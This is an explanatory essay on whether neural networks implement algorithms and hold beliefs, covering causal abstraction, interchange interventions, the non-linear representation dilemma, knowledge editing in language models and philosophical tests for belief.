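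When the designers ran a cluster analysis on the hidden units, the patterns fell into two main groups, vowels and consonants. Admirers took this as evidence that a network could discover a symbolic distinction that nobody had programmed into it. Networks that started from different weights formed similar groups.

Verschure looked at the features that the designers had trained the network to produce. Only 8 of the 24 features occurred in the codes for both vowels and consonants, and even those were unevenly distributed. "Voiced", for instance, was part of the code for 21 consonants and one vowel. Any network that gives similar internal states to sounds with similar codes would therefore separate vowels from consonants. All the networks had the same target codes, which also explains why different starting weights made little difference. Verschure concluded that such models still depended completely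 on a symbolic description that their designers had supplied.

The objection refutes the claim that NETtalk discovered vowels by itself, but it does not show that the grouping is unreal. A network can use a distinction it was taught, as children do. However, a cluster analysis gives evidence only about the upward direction. To test the downward direction, an experimenter could take the part of one hidden state that separates vowels from consonants, replace it with the same part of another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the distinction.

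The objection also doesn't apply equally to every network. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, without labels for the contents of squares, so its designers didn't supply the board in the way that NETtalk's designers supplied the features. Verschure's method is still a useful control, because researchers can use it to check how much of a distinction was already present in the training targets before they credit a network with it.

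### Theories that correct each other

Nagel's account suggests that scientists finish both theories and then look for bridges. Patricia Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy* (1986), argued that theories of the mind and brain co-evolve, and that each is used to correct the other. In one case, brain surgery left a man unable to form lasting memories of events, but he still got better at drawing in a mirror with practice he didn't remember. Findings like this led psychologists to divide memory into different kinds. Psychological tests were also needed to show what the man had lost, because the surgeon's record could only show what had been removed.

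Researchers studying Othello-GPT made a small correction of this kind. They found that linear probes on the activations worked better for "mine" and "yours" than for black and white, so they changed their high-level description of the board. They then used the new description to choose which directions to edit.

In a commentary on Smolensky's article, David Touretzky imagined a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever the temperature falls below a set point. Its switch bounces as it closes, so the temperature wobbles for a few milliseconds, which this simple rule doesn't predict. We could respond to the mismatch by ignoring the wobble as irrelevant to heating a house, calling it an error in carrying out the rule, complicating the rule so that it reproduces the wobble, or abandoning the rule and describing the springs and contacts instead. For a thermostat, nearly everyone would keep the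 simple rule. Touretzky thought the important question about language was whether the underlying network's effects are as trivial as a bouncing switch, and in 1988 he saw no convincing evidence either way.

A theorist who corrects the high-level description too far, adding a clause for every exception, eventually turns it into a copy of the low-level one that explains nothing the original didn't. Woodfield and Morton also pointed out that the lower level doesn't always give the better explanation. A child eats jelly with a spoon by making certain movements of the hand, head and mouth, but the child makes that particular series of movements because they are trying to eat the jelly.

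### Causal abstraction

These accounts leave open how to show that a particular network matches a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides an exact test. It especially suits neural networks because an experimenter can measure and set every unit, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

The test treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that calculates each variable from others. We run the model by setting the inputs and calculating the other variables from them. We can also intervene on a variable by replacing its mechanism with a fixed value, such as 9, and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

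Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Two maps connect them. The translation map, τ, assigns to each complete state of L the state of H that it counts as. The other map, ω, assigns to each intervention on L an intervention on H. The models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

To compute the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it. If the two sides always agree, H is an exact transformation of L. Since doing nothing counts as an intervention, the equation also covers ordinary behaviour. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states the same condition with a third map for inputs.

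In the upward direction, τ must be a function, so it can't assign two high-level states to one low-level state. In the downward direction, the maps must reach every state of H and every intervention on it, and the equation must hold for them. Neither map has to cover everything in L, because some patterns of activation may not correspond to any step of the algorithm. Several low-level states can translate to the same high-level state, so the definition allows for multiple realisation.

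In the simplest kind of match, a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables. We can build one by leaving out variables, merging variables into groups, and treating different values as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, a method that repeatedly passes along a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. If we leave out the comparisons, we have the list after each pass. If we merge the variables for each position, we have that position's history. If we then treat histories that end in the same value as the same, we have only the sorted list.

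A distributed representation doesn't divide into separate groups like this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore allows us to first redescribe the network with new variables that preserve all the information in the old ones. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under some acceptable redescription.

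### Looking for the first step of a sum

A made-up example shows how the test works. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers in two steps. It calculates S = a + b, and then outputs S + c. Network 1 gives the same answers with two hidden units:

g1 = S + 3c

g2 = S − c

output = (g1 + g2) ÷ 2

The output is always S + c, because the 3c in the first unit and the −c in the second add up to 2c, and we then divide by 2. But neither unit holds S by itself. To find out whether the network uses S anyway, we can run an interchange intervention. We give the network one input, the base, but replace part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input, the source.

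Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If we swap in the source's S and keep the base's c, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. This prediction is useful because neither input normally produces 12; the base gives 6 and the source gives 16.

The hidden state of Network 1 is (12, 0) for the base and (30, 2) for the source. We can recover both quantities from any hidden state:

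S = (g1 + 3 × g2) ÷ 4

c = (g1 − g2) ÷ 4

To change S from 3 to 9 without changing c, we add 6 to both units. The hidden state becomes (18, 6), and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's for any base and source. If S′ is the source's value of S and c comes from the base, the output is half the sum of S′ + 3c and S′ − c, which is S′ + c.

Network 2 also outputs a + b + c, but its hidden units hold a and b + c. Its hidden state is (1, 5) for the base and (4, 12) for the source.

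| System | What we swap in from the source | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | S | none | 12 |
| Network 1 | S, as a direction | (18, 6) | 12 |
| Network 1 | Unit g1 | (30, 0) | 15 |
| Network 1 | Unit g2 | (12, 2) | 7 |
| Network 2 | The unit for a | (4, 5) | 9 |
| Network 2 | The unit for b + c | (1, 12) | 13 |

Someone who swapped only single units would conclude that neither network contained S, which would be wrong for Network 1. Each of its units carries some of c as well as S, so swapping one unit changes both. When g1 is swapped, for example, the formulas give 7.5 for both S and c.

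An experimenter can also move the state in the wrong direction. The formula for S gives g2 three times as much weight as g1, but changing the units in those proportions until S equals 9 leads to (14.4, 7.2) and an output of 10.8, because c falls from 3 to 1.8. To swap S properly, the experimenter has to specify what stays fixed as well as what changes. No rotation of the two units can separate S from c here, because the directions of S and c aren't at right angles, so we need a more general linear map.

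Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to detect when two pairs of objects both match or both differ. A person could do this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements. They found no groups of hidden units that corresponded to these judgements, but rotating the space of activations was enough to find a match.

Network 2 fails for a more basic reason, which is that its hidden layer does not contain S. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce the hidden state (1, 5), but S is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. No function of the hidden state can give both values, so Network 2 does not meet the upward condition.

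We could repair this by adding a third hidden unit that holds a + b but has no connection to the output. The hidden state then determines S, and a probe would read S perfectly. But if we change the new unit's value from 3 to 9, the output stays at 6. Like the fuel gauge, this network passes the upward test but fails the downward one.

Whether Network 2 contains S, however, depends on which redescriptions we allow. If we may combine its hidden units with its inputs, we can define S as the sum of the two hidden units minus c. Setting this S to 9 would mean rewiring the second unit so that it always equals 9 + c minus the first unit. With the base input, the second unit would become 11 and the output would be 12. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same difficulty, where setting a variable also means replacing one of the circuit's mechanisms. It seems better to say that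 Network 2 lacks S, since the experimenter has to add a dependence that the original network doesn't have. But this judgement needs a principle to justify it. Without one, [a sufficiently free choice of translation could make almost any network fit].

The example also helps with a dispute about how to divide networks into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers who look for the one true set of parts. It argues that different divisions of a network may suit different purposes, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Network 1 supports this view, because both "it adds three numbers" and "it adds a and b, then c" are true of it, and the first is enough for someone who only wants to predict its answers. But the second is false of Network 2, at least in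 its hidden layer, whatever purpose the description serves.

### What a score of 85% means

Real networks rarely match an algorithm in every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy. Network 2 would then score 100%, which shows why the two inputs have to differ.

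Even a network with few possible inputs can have many swaps to test. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base and two sources. The network passes every test. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the swaps, so the score also depends on how they choose the sample.

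Suppose a network scores 85% on the search for S. This means that, for swaps like those in the sample, the algorithm predicted the output 85% of the time. It doesn't mean that the algorithm explains 85% of the network, or that the network uses S on 85% of its inputs. Very different networks could get this score:

- One is like Network 1 but can't store a value of S above 13. If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, 15 of the 100 combinations add up to more than 13, so 85% of swaps succeed. The algorithm is a good approximation with a clear limit.
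- Another is Network 2, tested on inputs where b is nearly always 0. Swapping the unit for a gives the predicted output whenever the base and the source have the same b. If b is 0 in 92% of inputs, that happens in about 85% of pairs, since 0.92² is about 0.85. But the hidden layer still contains no S.
- A third might use S every time but have a noisy output that is wrong in 15% of cases.

We can tell these networks apart by looking at the swaps that failed and by choosing new ones. Drawing b at random from the ten digits would reduce the second network's score to about 10%. The first network would still fail only for sums above 13, and the third would make mistakes that follow no pattern, even without a swap.

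Researchers also need to compare the score with the agreement expected by chance. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", and both are equally common, an unrelated change to the network may agree with the algorithm half the time. Chance agreement is much rarer for sums, so 85% is stronger evidence there. The usual score also ignores the size of an error. If the correct answer is 12, 13 counts as just as wrong as 50. Interchange accuracy is only one form of approximate abstraction, and under the general definition researchers can choose a measure that gives credit for close answers. They could also report the worst error, which an average can hide.

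Even a perfect score covers only a limited range of states. Interchange interventions use values that the network reaches on some actual input, so they don't show what would happen if someone pushed S far beyond those values.

Strictly speaking, a network that scores 85% doesn't implement the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can often find another algorithm that includes the exceptions and fits exactly. For the network that can't store more than 13, we would replace "S = a + b" with "S = a + b, or 13 if that is smaller", and the score would rise to 100%. This improves the explanation because one short clause accounts for every failure and lets us predict new ones.

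If the exceptions were scattered, we would need a long list of them, and the simpler algorithm might still be more useful for prediction. The simpler algorithm would also let us say that the network makes mistakes. When the network stores the wrong sum, its internal state misrepresents a + b according to the simpler algorithm, whereas an algorithm that includes every exception implies that the network did what it was supposed to do. So anyone who wants to say that a network's internal state can be wrong must sometimes be willing to prefer a description that fits the network imperfectly.

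## Ruling out translations that would fit any network

To test whether a network matches an algorithm, researchers must choose a translation map, which specifies which activations count as each step. If they can choose any map, they can make almost any algorithm fit. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already raised this problem for ordinary objects, arguing that even a rock or a wall runs any program if the mapping is unrestricted enough.

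### How a rock could run a program

Suppose a traffic-light program goes through the states red, green, amber and red again, and a rock warming in the sun passes through 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees. If we let 10.0 and 10.3 count as red, 10.1 as green and 10.2 as amber, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. We could match the same four temperatures to any other four-step program in the same way.

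Geiger and colleagues point out that arguments like this treat a program as having one undivided state at a time and put few constraints on the mapping. The mapping for the rock has to match only one sequence of states. A real traffic light may have a pedestrian button that brings on amber early when pressed during green. The mapping doesn't specify what we could do to the rock that would count as pressing the button.

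David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the states the program specifies if its inputs or earlier states had been different. He also required the system to have a separate part for each part of the program's state, and these parts must affect one another as the program's parts do.

Causal abstraction is an exact version of this requirement, because the network has to respond correctly when an experimenter swaps its internal states. So it seemed a network that passed this test couldn't be like the rock.

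### Why correct interventions are not enough

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved otherwise. If a network meets five assumptions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some translation map makes the network pass every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

- Someone could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of pieces of text.
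- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it, whether or not any input leads to that pattern.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

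None of these concerns how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the usual type of language model) with random weights almost certainly meets the second. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

A made-up example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network stores three digits, a, b and c, in separate units, adds them and rounds the total to a whole number. A silly algorithm for the same task first notes whether a is odd, then adds the digits, but outputs 0 if the note is wrong. In ordinary use the note is never wrong, so the algorithm always gives the correct sum. The network makes no such note, and a swap ought to reveal this. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), swapping in the source's note, "even", makes the note wrong, so the algorithm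 predicts an output of 0.

The map passes this test by first recoding the layer's activations as a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole input, like a serial number. One of these numbers can then serve as the note, because the input determines whether a is odd. Another number records everything else.

A swap puts the source's serial number in one place and leaves the base's in the others. No input produces this mixture, so the map can assign it any unused pattern of activations from which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) would work, since it adds up to 0.3, which rounds to 0. There are always unused patterns, because a small enough change in the activations doesn't alter the output, so infinitely many patterns lead to each output.

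Chalmers's requirement can't rule this out, because whoever builds the map first works out what every intervention should do and then makes the map give that result. The network itself only has to turn 0.3 into 0.

The proof requires units whose values have unlimited decimal places, which no computer has. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples.

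### Maps that learn the task themselves

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured how often the network's output after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. They compared maps that pick out single units, linear maps that rotate the space of activations, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks, whose complexity they could vary.

In one task, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first judges whether each pair matches fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer when the maps were linear, but fitted all three layers almost perfectly when the maps were non-linear. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

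The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Geiger and colleagues mention the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but the difficulty was largely confined to this algorithm. Even here, the non-linear map scored over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000. With 1,280,000 examples it never got above 55%, so it probably lacked the capacity to memorise that many.

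Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models. After a passage in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a model should predict "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order in which the names appear and uses that order to choose between them. Of the Pythia models they used, which had 31 million to 410 million weights, only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size 100% of the time. The largest model began to master the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

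This is probably because even random weights keep the names distinct, so the map can learn the task from the activations and steer the model towards the right name. But if the experimenter swaps nothing, a reversible map returns the activations unchanged, and an untrained model makes its usual mistakes. Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm to match the model's ordinary behaviour, so strictly speaking these models don't implement it, even with a score of 100%. The theorem doesn't apply to them either, since they don't solve the task.

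Checking a network's ordinary accuracy first would catch such cases, but it wouldn't catch a network that does the task well by another method. A further experiment dealt with that problem. The network received three pairs of objects, and had to answer "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. An algorithm can do this in at least two ways:

- The paired algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds.
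- The factored algorithm checks the middle pair by itself, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the paired algorithm and others to use the factored one, so they knew in advance which algorithm each network used. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored 100% in the layer where they had trained the network to store the steps. The wrong one scored about 75% on the paired networks and 65% on the factored ones. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

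This is the best evidence in the paper that linear maps can be used to tell algorithms apart. However, the training forced each network to keep each step in its own set of units, where it is easiest to find with a linear map. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would work if the training hadn't imposed this format.

### What linear maps assume

Allowing only linear maps rules out the trivial fits, but it requires assuming that the network encodes information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because dropping the assumption and allowing any map would rule nothing out.

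They cite evidence that some information in networks is not linear, such as the finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circle lies in a plane. A linear map can pick out that plane, and swapping all the activity in it swaps the day. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a clearer case. The direction of their activations stores the symbol and the order of magnitude stores its position, so no fixed set of directions belongs to one position.

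Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear format in a large pretrained language model. This is some support for linear maps, but most of the searches used linear methods, which would have missed a non-linear variable. Still, Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers relabelled the discs, so other apparent exceptions may also turn out to be linear.

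Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm relative to whatever class of maps we allow. Even if we allow every map, they think the claim is still meaningful, because the map could in principle be used to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want to explain more than a fixed list of inputs and outputs. We want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help with that.

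Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the internal state we had labelled "same" was at best about sameness of faces.

This seems right about what makes an explanation good. But it would be clearer not to say that a network "implements" the silly algorithm with the note, since most people would think the network makes the note. If we do use the word this broadly, we should always name the class of maps. "The network implements this algorithm under a rotation" is a substantial claim, but it may be empty if we leave out "under a rotation".

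### Testing the restrictions

The obvious restriction is to allow only simple maps. In the three-digit example, a map for the sum of a and b could be a rotation of three units, which takes three angles to specify. A table listing an answer for every swap would need 19,000 entries, one for each combination of the 1,000 base inputs and the 19 possible sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression in this way, though they add that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

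The experiments give this idea some support. As the 410-million-weight model learned to name the right person, simpler and simpler maps were enough. One- and two-layer maps eventually reached a perfect score, but linear maps came close only at the end of training.

But researchers haven't agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Those who trained probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it. Measuring the length of the map's description would probably be better than requiring the map to be linear, because a nonlinear map, such as one that follows a spiral, can still have a short formula. This measure would count against a table of 19,000 entries without assuming that every network stores information along straight lines. Some choice would remain, since the length depends on which operations we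 treat as basic.

Another possible restriction is to require that a map generalise to unseen inputs. In their main experiment on names, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences that could contain names from the training data. When they tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

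This result is impressive, but how much it shows depends on what was new about the test. In the task with two pairs of objects, each object was a list of random numbers, so almost all the test examples were new too, and the maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network. A map powerful enough to learn a general rule for comparing objects can apply it to new objects. Success on new inputs therefore shows that something has learned the rule, but that could be the map rather than the network.

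A harder test is to freeze the map and try it on a new kind of input that the network can handle. Geiger and colleagues describe work of this sort on deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, where the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped them predict which versions of a task a model would get right. If the map computed the answer itself, there would be no particular reason to expect it to predict the model's mistakes.

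Untrained networks can also serve as a control, as they did for probes and autoencoders. If a class of maps fits untrained networks as well as it fits a trained one, its score on the trained network is not evidence that the network has the algorithm, though the network may still have it.

This control can't identify a network that has learned a different algorithm. Researchers need other controls for that, such as the networks trained on the paired and factored algorithms. They could reasonably start with simple maps and make them more flexible only while the maps still fail on untrained networks and on networks known to use a rival algorithm. The final test should then use kinds of input that weren't used to choose the map. This procedure wouldn't prove that the map was right, but it would rule out every trivial fit described so far.

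### When more than one algorithm fits

Even under sensible restrictions, several algorithms can still fit a network. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

The network that stores a, b and c in separate units is a simple case. A rotation can describe its state by a + b, a − b and c. If we swap in the source's value of a + b and leave the other two alone, the network behaves as if it added a and b first. Similar rotations work for the other pairs of digits. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the results are:

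| Algorithm | Stored digits after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a and b, then c | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| Add b and c, then a | (1, 5.5, 6.5) | 13 | 13 |
| Add a and c, then b | (4.5, 2, 6.5) | 13 | 13 |

All three algorithms pass for every base and source. They don't conflict, because they all follow from a more detailed description in which the network stores three digits and adds them all at once. Each algorithm comes from merging two of the digits into a single variable. They would conflict only if we read them as claims about which digits the network adds first, and then all three would be false.

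Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, whose steps match the network's activations layer by layer. By that standard the finer description is better here, because it needs no translation. The coarser ones can still be true and useful.

The paired and factored algorithms always give the same final answer, but they can't both describe a layer that stores only the paired algorithm's two checks. If the middle pair doesn't match, both checks fail, whether or not the outer pairs match. Take one input in which only the first pair matches and another in which no pair matches. Under the factored algorithm, swapping in "the middle pair matches" should change the answer to "yes" for the first input and leave it "no" for the second. But the layer is in the same state for both inputs, so the same change to it can't produce both answers.

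Two descriptions are the same account at different levels of detail if we can get one from the other by merging or leaving out steps, without changing how we translate the activations. If we can get both from a more detailed description in this way, they are compatible summaries of it. They are rivals if one requires a layer to keep a distinction that the other implies the layer has lost.

Whether descriptions are rivals can also depend on how much detail they include. In modular addition, totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 11 + 3 = 2. Suppose two networks both represent each hour as a point on a clock face, with 30 degrees per hour. One network adds the angles. For 3 + 5, it adds 90 and 150 degrees to get 240, which is 8 o'clock. The other finds the point halfway between the two hours, which lies at 120 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 240 as well.

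Both networks place the hours on a circle, combine their positions and read the answer from an angle. This coarse description explains why neither makes special provision for totals over 12. But adding angles and finding midpoints are rival accounts of how either network combines the positions. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network that finds midpoints can't add them, but the one that adds angles can. The midpoint for 2 + 6 is also only half as far from the centre as the midpoint for 4 + 4, though both sums make 8. If noise disturbs the activations, the midpoint network should therefore make more mistakes on 2 + 6 than on 4 + 4, and the angle-adding network should do equally well on both.

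## Telling psychological states from near-psychological ones

In the 1960s the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed some men two photographs of the same woman, identical except that he had retouched one to make her pupils larger. The men's own pupils widened more when they looked at the retouched picture. Most said the pictures were the same, a few thought she looked softer or prettier in one, and nobody mentioned her pupils.

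Something in these men carried information about the size of the woman's pupils and affected how they responded, so it was functionally real. But it would be odd to say that they believed her pupils were large when they hadn't noticed any difference. Philosophers have therefore proposed further tests for beliefs, desires and percepts, but these tests don't always give the same result.

### Four places to draw the boundary

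Dennett drew one boundary in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). If someone snatches their hand off a hot stove, we can explain why by saying that it hurt. If we ask how they knew that it hurt, we can say only that they did. Any further explanation has to describe nerves and brain processes. Dennett called the explanation that cites pain personal and the one that cites nerves subpersonal. His test is whether a state helps to explain what the whole person did, or only how the person's parts made it possible.

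This test is too easy to pass, because we can reword a claim about part of a person as a claim about the whole person. As the philosopher Robert Rupert notes in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, we can say that certain cells in Joe's visual system are firing, or that Joe is in the state of having those cells firing. The second sentence attributes the state to Joe as a whole, but it describes the same event. So we need another way to decide which states belong to the person.

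In 1978, Stich distinguished beliefs from "subdoxastic" (below belief) states, which supply information to our beliefs but differ from them in two ways. We can normally become aware of our beliefs and state them, and we can combine a belief with almost any other belief to reach a conclusion. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Noam Chomsky's theory of language is wrong. Your language system may store that rule and use it whenever you speak, but you still won't conclude that Chomsky is wrong, as you would if you believed that English had the rule.

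A state can have one of Stich's two marks without the other. Someone who can't admit that their marriage is failing may open a separate bank account and stop planning next summer's holiday, so the state affects their planning without reaching awareness. A student may recite a formula in a physics class but never think of using it on the same problem in a workshop. Whether or not we call these states beliefs, the label leaves out something we need to know to predict what the person will do.

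Zenon Pylyshyn's test is whether a process is cognitively penetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs or goals can change it in a way that makes sense given what those beliefs and goals are about. Worry about an exam might blur someone's vision, but that wouldn't count, because blurred vision isn't a sensible response to any belief about the exam.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how the test works. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones, which make it look longer. If you measure the lines, you will believe and say that they are equal, but the second will still look longer. What you say is therefore penetrable by the new belief, while the process that determines how the lines look is not.

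This test works well for separating thought from the processes that supply it, but it handles percepts badly. One line's appearing longer is a conscious state that you can describe, and until you measured the lines it was your reason for thinking that they differed. Yet it wouldn't count as psychological if every psychological state had to be penetrable. Attention also complicates the test, because people can often reverse a Necker cube by looking at a different corner, which seems to show that their goals affect what they see. Pylyshyn replied that moving attention changes the input to vision but not the visual process itself. His reply is plausible, but it makes penetrability harder to demonstrate.

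Smolensky draws the boundary at the edge of his conceptual level, the level of consciously used concepts. Hess's subjects all had the ordinary concept of pupil size. If it's enough that people use the concept consciously on some occasions, the test wrongly counts the state in these men as conceptual. If they had to be using it consciously at the time, the test gives the right answer but is then much the same as Stich's requirement of awareness.

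### Whether persons need a level of their own

Rupert argues in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level* that we should stop looking for a separate personal level. Many philosophers think we know facts about this level through introspection, common sense or analysis of concepts, and that cognitive science then finds the mechanisms behind them. Rupert objects that scientists choose models by how well the models fit replicable data. He has found no case in which cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model because a worse one agreed with claims about a personal level.

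He also argues that people can have properties that their parts lack without occupying a level of their own. A person has a height, for example, while an arm has only a length. Experimenters count their subjects and record who produced which data, but this only requires telling one organism from another.

Rupert thinks that good models of behaviour combine different kinds of states. How far someone will stand from a spider, for example, may depend on a belief that it is harmless, an automatic fear and a memory of a previous bite. A model that predicts the distance needs to include all three and how they interact, but sorting them into personal and subpersonal wouldn't improve its predictions. He allows that beliefs and conscious states may well appear in our best models, but behaving differently from other states wouldn't put them on a separate level, just as gases don't form a separate level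 of nature because they behave differently from solids.

This seems right as an argument against levels, but it doesn't make the four tests useless. If we tell the person that the spider is plastic, the belief should change at once, but the fear may hardly change. A mixed model has to include that difference, and penetrability is one way to describe it.

It also becomes natural to treat the boundary as a matter of degree. A state may combine with many of a person's beliefs or only a few, and the person may be able to report it easily, only with prompting, or not at all. Once we know these facts, we may learn nothing more by asking whether the state is really a belief. The drawback is that "near-psychological" no longer names a single class of states, so anyone who uses the term has to say which marks of belief are missing.

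### Whether a belief can be a separate cause

All these tests assume that we can pick out one belief among others. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon questioned this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990).

Their argument begins with the way people ordinarily explain actions. Suppose Alice believes that she can read her email at the office and that her assistant, whom she needs to see, will be there. Either belief would be enough to make her go, but we assume she might have gone only because of her belief about the email. We also assume that she could lose one belief and keep the other. So we ordinarily understand beliefs to be separate causes.

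Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output. They trained another network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs", and its weights differed throughout. They found no weight or group of weights that held the extra proposition. Each network also used its weights together for every judgment, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, but not another, had contributed to a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

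Andy Clark argued that groups of similar activation patterns could be the separate states that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had failed to find among a network's weights. Their paper "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" had anticipated this kind of reply. An activation pattern lasts only while the network is working on a question, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. If the belief is instead a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, it depends on the weights, which are responsible for all the network's dispositions at once.

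The reply therefore works for a thought someone is having now, but it doesn't solve the problem of stored beliefs. A made-up network suggests that this problem is smaller than it looks. The network has two inputs and one output, which is the number of legs an animal has. We enter "dog" as (1, 1) and "bird" as (1, −1), and the weights are 3 and 1. The output is 3 + 1 = 4 for a dog and 3 − 1 = 2 for a bird. Both weights contribute to each output, so neither weight stores either fact by itself.

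However, we can split the weights (3, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1). When the input is "bird", the (2, 2) part contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the answer, and the (1, −1) part contributes 1 + 1 = 2. So the fact about dogs plays no part in the answer about birds, even though the facts share both weights. We can also change one fact without changing the other. Adding (2, −2) to the weights makes them (5, −1), and the output is then six legs for birds and still four for dogs.

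The separation is this clean only because the patterns for "dog" and "bird" are at right angles. The network's answer for a cat, entered as (1, 0.5), would change from 3.5 legs to 4.5, because the cat's pattern overlaps with the bird's. The network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built also had hidden units, so its weights may not separate so cleanly. But they were wrong to infer that two beliefs can't be separate causes if they share all their weights.

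In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used similar arithmetic to edit facts in language models. They treated one set of weights as a store that returns information about a subject, and calculated a change to those weights that would alter what the store returned for one subject while disturbing others as little as possible. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also did so when they worded the prompt differently.

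Later studies limit what we can conclude from such edits. Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, found that edited models often failed to update other facts that should have changed as well. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to hear Italian in the queue. Edits like these suggest that single facts are at least partly separable in a language model, but a fact that changes without its consequences does badly on Stich's test of inference.

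### Standards for belief in a language model

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein turned the question into a set of requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They proposed four standards, each of which an internal state can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually track the truth on subjects that the model has had a chance to learn about.
- Coherence: if the state marks a sentence as true, it should mark the sentence's negation as false, and so on for other logical relations.
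- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and chemistry.
- Use: the state should affect what the model does, which requires the causal evidence on the ladder described earlier.

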